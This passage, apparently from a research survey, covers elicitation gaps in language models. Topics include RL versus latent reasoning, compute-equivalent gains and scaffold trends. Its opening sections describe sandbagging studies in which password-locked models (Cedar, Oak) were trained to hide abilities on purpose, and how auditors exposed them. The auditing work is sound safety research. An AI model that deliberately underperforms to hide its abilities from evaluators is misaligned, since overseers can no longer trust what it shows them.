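In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested larger models under more realistic conditions. Two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B were trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One, called Cedar, held back on many kinds of task, while the other, Oak, held back only on hacking challenges. The testers did not know which of five models were locked.

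The testers tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts. Cedar improved less under prompting than two ordinary models did, so prompting gave no sign of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on one correct solution worked every time, and it always raised Cedar's score above what it achieved with the password. Fine-tuning on one solution also raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13.

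The password score was therefore a lower bound on the models' maximum performance. Locking may have slightly damaged the models in a way the password didn't fully reverse, or the solved example may have taught them something about the task. Part of the gain may also be luck, because the testers trained for many rounds and kept the one that scored best on the evaluation itself.

The ordinary models, which had no deliberately hidden abilities, improved too. One solved example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and another model without a lock gained 10 points on hard science questions. At tic-tac-toe, most of the models reached nearly 100 percent after one example. The tic-tac-toe gain is weak evidence of hidden skill, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves it had just seen. A large gain after one example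 can come from a lock, an ordinary elicitation gap or a loophole in the test, and its size doesn't show which.

The choice of example also mattered. Training Cedar on a single science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. Oak, which was locked only on hacking, gained nothing on those challenges from examples of other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues had found much better transfer, with training on one subject unlocking others even when each had its own password. Oak's narrower lock is more worrying for testers, because they can only write examples for abilities they think to look for.

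### How far planted abilities resemble natural ones

Planted abilities may well be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong version of each model to be good at the task before hiding that skill, which may make it easier to bring out than a skill that a model picked up incidentally from ordinary text. The lock is also a simple rule, while a natural failure may depend on the wording of the request in many ways. To check whether the order of training mattered, the researchers used small networks that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Networks trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that learned the skill first and received the lock later. They still needed only a small number of examples, which suggests that the main result doesn't depend on adding the lock at the end.

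Prompting may work better on ordinary models than on password-locked ones. Locking trains a model to hide an ability on every prompt that lacks the password, whereas nobody trained GPT-3 to resist "Let's think step by step". Cedar's failure to respond to prompts is therefore weak evidence that prompting fails to reveal abilities that nobody deliberately hid.

These experiments also don't cover methods that nobody has invented yet. The password restores the performance the strong model had when used in one particular way. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show what the same model could do with tools or a better scaffold.

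Password-locked models are therefore most useful for showing that an elicitation method can miss an ability, because the ability is known to be there. Success on them is weaker evidence that a method works, because their hidden abilities may be easier to elicit than those of ordinary models.

### Watching an ability form during training

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied abilities that nobody had planted. They trained small diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, to draw coloured circles from a set of numbers giving the colour and size. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training pictures, and used another network to check whether each drawing had the right colour and size.

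The researchers saved copies of the model throughout its 20,000 training steps and tried three ways of getting each copy to produce small blue circles. The first was an ordinary request. The second was an exaggerated request for a much stronger blue than the training data contained. The third was to add more of the network's internal signal for "blue" and subtract some of its signal for "large".

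With ordinary requests for small blue circles, some of the five training runs succeeded nearly every time after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. With the exaggerated requests or the interventions, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. So for at least 2,000 steps, the models could draw small blue circles but didn't when asked normally.

Two results suggest that the special methods did not supply the ability themselves. Before about 6,000 steps neither method worked, although both gave the model the same help as they did later. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that reads the request and put it into earlier copies of the model. Ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the special methods. By that point the model could evidently already draw the circle but had not yet learned to connect the request to that ability.

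When training labels were incomplete, ordinary requests took longer to reveal what a model could do. In an experiment with coloured shapes, the researchers left the colour out of half the training requests for red triangles, then asked the model for blue triangles. Exaggerated requests succeeded every time after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary ones still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, the model saw men with and without hats but only hatless women in training, and then had to generate women wearing hats. Interventions began to work at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary requests still didn't work when training ended at two million.

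### Why a gradual change can look sudden

Le and colleagues' steering experiment shows how a smooth change inside a network can produce a jump in its score. In the model they examined most closely, about 80 percent of the rise in accuracy occurred while the internal value moved through roughly a third of its range. If training moved such a value at a steady rate over 10,000 steps, for example, accuracy would rise very little for the first 4,500 steps, climb quickly over the next 3,200 and then barely change. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the model had suddenly learned something, although the internal value had been changing at the same rate throughout.

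Researchers have found real cases of this in "grokking", where a network's performance on new examples improves sharply long after it has memorised its training data. Measurements inside such networks show that the solution develops gradually before the scores improve.

In the models Park and colleagues studied, unlike in grokking, the ability itself appeared abruptly at about 6,000 steps, even when they measured it with interventions. The delay came afterwards, while the network learned to respond to ordinary requests. In both cases, scores under ordinary prompts stay flat and then jump. But a researcher looking inside a grokking network could see the ability developing, while an internal check on Park's models could detect it only once it had appeared.

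Some abilities also appear suddenly in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each size it used saved copies from ten training runs, each with a different random starting point. Training was smooth overall, but particular abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. The timing depended on the starting point. In these cases the score jumped because the model had gained a new ability, so not every sudden gain reveals an ability the model already had.

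### What small image models can say about language models

Park's results are strong evidence that a network can have an ability that it doesn't show when asked normally, because the researchers could repeat the experiment, compare five runs and inspect the network at every stage. The results are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in large language models. Drawing a small blue circle only requires combining two simple properties. Unlike people who use a released model, the researchers also knew exactly which ability to look for and which internal signals to change, and they tried several strengths of each change and kept the best.

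The timing also differs, because an elicitation overhang concerns a finished model, while most of the delay that Park and colleagues measured ended before training did. The closer parallels are the runs that never responded to ordinary requests and the model that didn't produce women in hats when asked. Those networks finished training with an ability that only an unusual method would reveal. In the circle experiments, an exaggerated request was enough, without access to the network's internals.

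*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports a similar effect in 18 language models. Adding the same numbers to a model's internal values for every question improved scores on 17 tasks as much as light fine-tuning did. Because these numbers didn't vary with the question, whatever distinguished one answer from another had to come from the original model.

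## Whether training reveals reasoning or creates it

Observed capability rose sharply from 2024 on with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, especially in mathematics and programming. Developers make these models by training a base model further, which changes its weights. If the base models could already do most of the reasoning, they had a large elicitation overhang, and a cheaper method might have revealed it earlier. If the further training created the ability, testers did not overlook it in the base models.

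Scores alone cannot show whether training reveals reasoning or creates it. Greenblatt and colleagues could use a password to bring out the full ability of their locked models, but a base model has no such password. Researchers have instead given base models many attempts at each problem, tried to reproduce the gain from training with very small changes, and looked for problems that only the trained model can solve. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters.

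### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer against the known one or runs the model's code against tests. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt's score with the group average and adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

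This method learns only from attempts that the model itself produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every attempt in a group fails, each attempt's reward equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from that group. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and makes eight attempts per group, about 92 percent of its groups contain no success. The problems that most need a new approach therefore contribute least to training. This is a good theoretical reason to expect the method to reveal abilities more than it creates them.

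In distillation, by contrast, the developer trains a model on full solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, so the examples can contain methods that the weaker model would never have tried.

### What many attempts can show

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, can be high even for an ability that rarely works. If an ability works in 1 percent of tries, pass@64 is about 47 percent (1 − 0.99^64) and pass@256 is about 92 percent.

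Correct answers scattered among many samples are useless to someone who cannot pick them out. If a model is right 1 percent of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones, about five in six accepted answers are still wrong. Researchers who compute pass@k on maths benchmarks use the answer key, but a user with a new problem doesn't have one. Pass@k at large k measures what a model can produce, but it may greatly overstate how many problems a user could solve with it.

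A benchmark score averages over many problems, so a trained model can beat its base model at one attempt and lose to it at 256. As an invented example, suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 2 percent and its pass@256 is 99 percent. Suppose the trained model solves 60 of the problems 90 percent of the time and the other 40 never. Its pass@1 is 54 percent and its pass@256 is 60 percent. The trained model is much more useful, although it can solve fewer problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains that real reversals of this kind happen because training pushes the success rate towards 100 percent on some problems and lowers it on others.

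Several of these studies use the AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Lucky guesses are rarer there than on multiple-choice tests, but 256 random guesses would still include a correct answer 23 percent of the time.

### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several open-weight models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. On mathematics, the trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, at 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained counterpart. Another trained model started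 nearly 30 percent ahead of its base model but lost that lead as the number of attempts increased.

If anything, the comparison was unfair to the base models, because Yue and colleagues gave them no solved examples in the prompt. Without such examples, base models often give nonsensical answers or use the wrong format.

To check whether the base models had caught up by luck, the researchers read the reasoning behind their rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 problems in less than 5 percent of attempts, and 24 of those had at least one solution that was sound throughout. On the 2024 AIME, five of the six problems the researchers could judge had at least one sound solution. The samples are small, but they suggest that luck produced only a minority of the base models' rare successes.

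Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. They concluded that this kind of training makes good solutions more likely but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning, whereas distillation can.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues picked 29 GSM8K problems that a small maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then drew 64 answers to each problem from the model from before that training. It solved 78 percent of the problems within eight tries and all 29 within 64.

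The result is less striking than it sounds, because the original model already solved these problems on 23.5 percent of single tries. It had counted as failing because its most likely answer was wrong. A user who asked a few times and compared the answers might have noticed that it could solve them. Success on problems this close to the model's reach is weak evidence about the much harder ones that made reasoning models famous.

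### Recovering the gain with small changes

Researchers can also test for latent reasoning by steering the base model without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal values that made the model write that kind of step.

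They then had the base model solve problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state determined which direction to add. This recovered about 76 percent of the accuracy gap for four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, while altering about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. For four distilled models, it recovered 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new steps or changes old ones.

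The 76 percent average combines very different results for small and large models. On the two harder sets of problems, the method recovered about 93 percent of the gap for the two smallest models but only about 52 percent for those with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models are more like the ones people use, so the lower figure may be the better guide. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result for distilled models could reflect a limit of their method instead of a real difference in what the training taught. The method also needs the finished reasoning model to determine when to act, so nobody could have used it to discover the ability before that model existed.

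*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95 percent. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, 100 of them hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is too little to hold much of a new way of solving problems, so most of what the model needed was probably already in the weights. Donoway and colleagues propose a related measure, which divides the useful information absorbed in training by the number of parameters trained.

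Closing half of a gap can mean little, however, if the gap is largely a matter of answer format. Du and colleagues marked every answer twice to separate format from correctness. Strict marking required a correct answer inside the tags that the training rewarded, while lenient marking accepted a correct answer in any form. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent under strict marking, but only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent under lenient marking, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Most of the apparent progress came from the model learning to put its answer inside the tags.

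Ordinary prompting also recovers some of the gain. Du and colleagues put a few solved examples in the base model's prompt, much as researchers had done with GPT-3, and compared its results with those of a trained model that saw no examples. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Base model, no examples | Base model, a few examples | Trained model, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
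| GSM8K | 39.6 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| MATH-500 (harder) | 36.0 | 45.2 | 61.4 |

On GSM8K, the easier benchmark, prompting the base model with examples recovered 97 percent of the gain from training, but on MATH-500 it recovered 36 percent. A tester who prompted the base model well could have found that much of the improvement before training.

### Training that makes unsolved problems solvable

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training can create an ability by improving the simpler skills that make it up. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 percent of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70 percent, it solves the problem 17 percent of the time. A tester who made 128 attempts before training would probably see no successes.

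To test this, the researchers invented four systems of calculation that could not have appeared in the models' training data. In one, a value is three letters, and combining two values means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

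Before training, the models had failed some of these test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 percent of those problems at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60 percent on the ones they solved. Accuracy on the individual steps predicted accuracy on the whole calculation well. Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

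This is good evidence that training on simple steps can enable a model to solve complex problems. It does not settle whether the ability is new, because by a standard statistical rule, 128 failures show only that the true success rate is probably below 2.3 percent. The rate on some of those problems may have been 0.24 percent, as in the five-step example, in which case the untrained model would have solved them occasionally in a few thousand tries.

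Cai and colleagues tried to move the limit that Yue and colleagues had found. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find those just inside and just outside its reach. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 such problems, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

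The new method raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models across three maths benchmarks, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 test problems unsolved, and models trained with the new method solved 226 of them. The trained models also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved in total.

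The worked solutions brought in outside information, so the result does not show that rewards alone can create reasoning. But a few dozen solutions cannot contain the answers to 226 different problems. When a little training brings out a lot of ability, this usually suggests that the ability was already there. By that test, much of this gain looks latent, although the pass@256 test suggests it is new.

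The baseline may also understate what the starting models could do. One of the five, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, was already a reasoning model, but it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7 percent within 256 attempts. Scores that low suggest that the test conditions held it back. If so, it could already solve some of the "unsolved" problems before the training.

Du and colleagues found a smaller gain that is harder to explain away, because it came from rewards alone and remained under lenient marking. Progress in their short runs had levelled off only because the training schedule kept shrinking the updates. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. The short runs alone would have suggested that reinforcement learning taught the model little beyond formatting.

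They also found a small set of internal features that the model depends on for arithmetic. Switching those features off in a trained model lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8 to 24.2 percent. Forcing them on in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added. The trained model kept these features active throughout an answer, while in the base model their activity faded. Training had apparently taught the model to sustain a computation it could already begin, which a fixed intervention could not replicate.

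### What the trained model does differently

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested several of these explanations on the same model and problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the base and trained models on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The last row shows a hybrid of the two models.

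| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

Training nearly doubled the score at one attempt, but the base model could match that score with only about four attempts. The same was true of a model twice the size. By 256 attempts, the trained and base models scored the same. Training reduced the attempts needed to reach the one-attempt score about fourfold and, more usefully, meant the user didn't have to pick the right answer out of four.

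In the hybrid, both models predict each next token. If their most likely choices agree, the base model writes the token as usual. If they differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, yet in the main experiment the hybrid recovered 90.5 percent of the trained model's advantage over the base model at one attempt. At 256 attempts, the hybrid solved more problems than the trained model, by more than chance would explain. The hybrid's lead over the base model was less certain.

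Some of the borrowed tokens were easy to imitate. Every hybrid answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word, with no other help, its score rose from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the gain from training.

The rest was much harder to reproduce. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it rechecks something, but inserting that word by a fixed rule cut the base model's score to 4.5 percent. Making the base model favour its own more probable solutions gave no consistent improvement on AIME problems. In a sample of successful hybrid answers, three quarters of the trained model's changes replaced one ordinary word with another. Each replacement affects everything that follows, and the hybrid's answers were about 6,200 tokens long, nearly twice as long as the base model's.

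If the base model can write 96 percent of a good answer, it evidently already has most of the skill. But the remaining 4 percent consists of the right word at the right moment, and nobody has found a way to supply that without the trained model. Users could have found the trick of starting with "Alright" by chance, as GPT-3's players found theirs, and on these problems it would have shown them a third of what training later brought out. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never write, since no finite number of attempts can list everything a model might produce.

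The published experiments probably understate how much reasoning ability the largest training runs create. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* trained its models for 100 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used a version from step 460. Leading developers can train for far longer, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that the gains in reasoning arrive late. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on o1 because OpenAI has not released its base model.

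### Defining the difference by what a model can reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation and creation in a way that does not depend on the training method. They call the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts, search and training its "accessible support". Training that makes behaviours in this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. The set is limited to what the model can practically produce because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so almost nothing is strictly out of reach.

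Training on examples from a stronger model can teach a model new methods, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model can only change how often the model does things it already does. This contradicts the common view that reinforcement learning discovers and training on examples merely copies. In the idealised case, the chance of each answer after reinforcement learning is proportional to its chance before training multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour.

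Suppose a model initially gives the right answer 1 percent of the time, and training gives that answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. If the training setting β is 0.5, the model ends up giving the right answer about 7 percent of the time. At 0.2 the figure is 60 percent, and at 0.1 it is over 99 percent. A modest change in β can therefore raise scores sharply without adding anything to what the model could do. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero however large the reward.

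Li and Liu divide the possibilities into four regimes.

| Regime | Base model's behaviour | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already does the task under ordinary use | Examples or rewards make it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but does so within many attempts | Training makes the rare successes common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Needs a run of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps change how attempts unfold |
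| Unsupported | Never produces the behaviour | New information or a different model |

Tail reweighting is the easiest to mistake for creation because it can greatly raise a score. Li and Liu's test for it, which Yue and colleagues ran, is whether the base model succeeds when given more attempts. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can take part in creation, but they credit the search, tools or feedback that made the new solutions available to it.

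### A ten-step calculation

The three-letter system in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* shows how the definition works and where it is hard to apply. In the paper's arithmetic, the model's assumed accuracy on each operation is 30 percent before training and 70 percent afterwards, and one error makes the result wrong.

| Operations | Success per attempt before training | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Success per attempt after training |
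|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 11 | 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 412 | 285 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 169,000 | 117,000 | 1 in 35 |
| 20 | 1 in 29 billion | 20 billion | 1 in 1,250 |

Suppose the budget is 256 attempts. With two operations, the untrained model succeeds many times, so the gain from training is tail reweighting and counts as elicitation. With five, it has a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so two careful testers could easily reach opposite verdicts. With ten, the untrained model would almost certainly fail every time, while the trained model would almost certainly succeed at least once. Training has then enlarged what the model can reach, which counts as creation under Li and Liu's definition.

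Yet the training had the same effect in every row, making single operations more reliable. The developer also had to train on single operations. If it had trained on ten-step problems and rewarded only the final answer, nearly every group of attempts would have failed and the model would have learned nothing. The ten-step case falls in the barrier-crossing regime because the developer rewarded the separate steps.

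A user could also have solved the ten-step problem without any training, by using a scaffold that splits the calculation into ten operations and sends them to the model one at a time. If a program can check each result, an operation that succeeds 30 percent of the time takes about 3.3 tries on average, and the whole calculation takes about 33. Without a checker, the scaffold could ask for each result many times and keep the most common answer, which works as long as the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

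A tester who sampled only whole solutions would therefore credit training with an ability that the scaffold had already brought out of the original weights. Li and Liu allow for this by defining reach relative to a budget and a way of using the model. So the claim that training created an ability is always partly a claim about the methods people had tried before training, and a better scaffold can overturn it later.

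No scaffold helps if the model doesn't know the rules of the system. A random guess at three letters has a 1 in 17,576 chance of being right, and splitting the problem into steps only adds more guesses. Someone has to supply the rules through training or in the prompt, so that information did not come from the original weights.

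## Estimates of the gap across many models

Elicitation gaps in different models are hard to compare because researchers report them in points on different tests. GPT-3 gained 36 points on arithmetic problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 20 points on web research, but it is unclear which gain was larger, since a rise from 20 to 40 percent on one test may be easier than a rise from 90 to 95 on another. To estimate how large the gap usually is and whether it is growing, researchers have converted such gains into extra training compute or months of ordinary progress.

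### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which measures how much more training compute would produce the same improvement as a given "post-training enhancement". These enhancements include anything that improves a model after its initial training, from a better prompt to fine-tuning the model to use a web browser. The calculation has four steps.

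1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to score p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 9.6 percent of the problems when its prompt showed only final answers (p) and 29.9 percent when the prompt showed written steps (p*), a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Google trained every PaLM model on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to size, and the 540-billion-parameter model took about 9 times as much (540 ÷ 62). That model solved 17.9 percent without written steps, so matching the smaller model's 29.9 percent without them would take more than 9 times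 the smaller model's training compute.

This is a lower bound because no PaLM model reached 29.9 percent without written steps, so a specific figure requires extrapolation. If every further ninefold increase in compute added the same 8.3 points, reaching 29.9 percent would take about 200 times the original compute. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated in a similar way for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. They got figures as high as 1.2 million and thought some of them implausible.

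The table gives some of their estimates. Fine-tuning cost is a share of the original training compute, and inference cost is a multiple of the cost without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps (chain of thought) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 |
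| Toolformer: a model learns to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS: an agent searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programs | None | About 80 |
| Orca: a small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |
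| Minerva: fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on harder maths | 10% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1 percent would be $500,000 and 0.01 percent would be $5,000. Far more organisations can afford these amounts than can afford to train such a model.

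The costs leave out human labour, which can be the larger expense. One enhancement in the survey took about 0.001 percent of the training compute, but its developers first had people mark 800,000 steps of reasoning as right or wrong. At five seconds per step, that would take more than a thousand hours.

### Why the multiples overstate what users can still find

Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from the papers that introduced the enhancements and ran no experiments of their own. The researchers who wrote those papers had reason to choose benchmarks that favored their methods. The figure for written steps is also inflated because Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, so the extra compute produced less improvement than it should have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains.

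The measure breaks down when extra compute doesn't help. On the logic task "Web of Lies", PaLM scored 50 percent at every size with ordinary prompts. No amount of extra compute seemed to raise the score, so the gain from written steps would be infinite, which reflects a poor baseline more than a powerful method. An enhancement can also have a huge gain on one task and none on another, whereas a larger training run usually improves nearly everything. Toolformer, for example, did no better at translation, even though it had a translation tool. The biggest gain in the survey, over 3,900 for InstructGPT, was in how often people preferred its answers, which OpenAI had trained it to improve. InstructGPT gained nothing on many other language tests.

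Gains from agent scaffolding are even harder to express as an equivalent amount of training compute, because a bare model can't browse the web or run code, however much compute went into training it. The estimate for the LATS scaffold compares GPT-3.5 using LATS with GPT-4 under ordinary prompting, on programming problems that suit both. METR (2024) had trouble using methods like LATS when it compared scaffolds across GPT-3.5 and three versions of GPT-4, because LATS is designed for agents that can submit several answers and learn from the feedback, which METR's tasks didn't allow.

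The gains from different techniques also can't simply be multiplied together. For written steps, solved examples and a model that picks the best solution, the product would be 9 × 26 × 26, or about 6,000 times the training compute, which is implausible. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains fall well below the product but had too few studies to check. The nearest evidence in their data is Minerva's result on GSM8K, where fine-tuning alone was equivalent to about 5 times the training compute, and fine-tuning combined with taking the most common of many answers was equivalent to about 6 times.

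The survey measures how much enhancements improved fairly raw models as of 2023. Developers now build most of these enhancements into their products before release, including instruction training, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. Users of current models already have those gains, so the survey is a poor guide to how much overhang remains. It is better evidence of how much cheap methods could add before developers had adopted them.

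### The best scores at a fixed training budget

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tracks how much post-training can get out of a given amount of initial training. The study combined about 5,000 existing results with new tests of roughly 2,400 open-weight models. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a curve giving the score that only the top 2 percent of post-trained models exceed at each level of compute. This curve should rise over time if people keep finding better ways to train existing models further.

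They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four benchmarks of knowledge, science and general reasoning, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Newer models kept scoring above the old curve on the hardest problems in a set of competition maths, and to a lesser extent on instruction following.

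The gap between base models and the best post-trained ones also depended on the subject. Base models scored close to the best post-trained models on a broad knowledge test, but far below them on maths and following instructions. A tester who looked only at a base model would therefore estimate its knowledge roughly correctly but badly underestimate its maths ability.

Not all of the rise in maths is evidence of an overhang. Some of the newer models are old base models with better post-training, and these already had all or most of an ability that earlier users missed. Others are new base models that may have learned from better data at the same compute. The four stable curves are also limited evidence against an overhang, because a curve stays stable when nobody has found a better method, even if one exists. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe could raise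 the curve at the same compute.

### Scaffolds converge on one benchmark

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two trend lines on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. One line follows the strongest model of each period in a minimal ReAct scaffold, and the other follows the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then.

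The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. That could be a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If the minimal scaffold solved 40 percent of problems, a relative gain of 40 percent would bring the total to 56 percent, and a gain of 40 points would bring it to 80 percent. Either way, the scaffold mattered more than a new model, because even the newest models in the minimal scaffold had not caught up with the best agents of the previous generation.

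The most recent results in the 2025 edition show the lines converging. AISI offers three possible explanations and doesn't choose between them:

- Scaffolds may really add less than they used to, perhaps because developers now train models to plan and use tools without help.
- The benchmark may be nearly exhausted. When both agents solve most of the problems, there is little room left for a difference.
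- Outside developers may need time to build good scaffolds for a new model, in which case the gap will open again once they have had it.

Claude Opus 4.6 scores nearly the same with its two scaffolds on *RoadmapBench*, where scores are still low. This result favours the first explanation, at least for programming. But it covers only one model and two scaffolds, and the delay in building better scaffolds could still be the explanation.

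### Larger budgets reopen the gap

AISI had published no second edition by late October 2026, but it had published several shorter pieces on how much computation agents need. Testers limit how many steps or tokens an agent can use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025, these limits hardly mattered in hacking tests, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and a larger budget mostly raised the cost. That has changed since November 2025. AISI, working with the AI security company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

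In the summer of 2026, AISI reported that raising token limits changed the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. If newer models benefit most from extra tokens, a fixed limit understates their ability more than that of older models, which makes progress look slower than it is. So the gap due to scaffolds may have shrunk on SWE-bench while the gap due to limited inference compute grew in hacking.

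The result doesn't hold for every kind of task. Quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's token budget made almost no difference on METR's tasks, perhaps because the original budget was already enough.

Estimates of performance on smaller budgets can also be too low. METR has plotted time horizon against cost by recording what an agent would have achieved if someone had stopped it early. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the experiments on password-locked models, thinks these curves are "probably very underelicited" as a measure of the best performance at a given price. GPT-5, for example, often leaves part of a task until its budget is almost gone, so stopping it early makes it look worse than an agent that had planned for a small budget from the start.

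### Turning a gain into months

Time horizons offer a more intuitive unit than training compute. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every D months, and a new method multiplies one model's time horizon by r, the method is worth

months = D × log₂(r)

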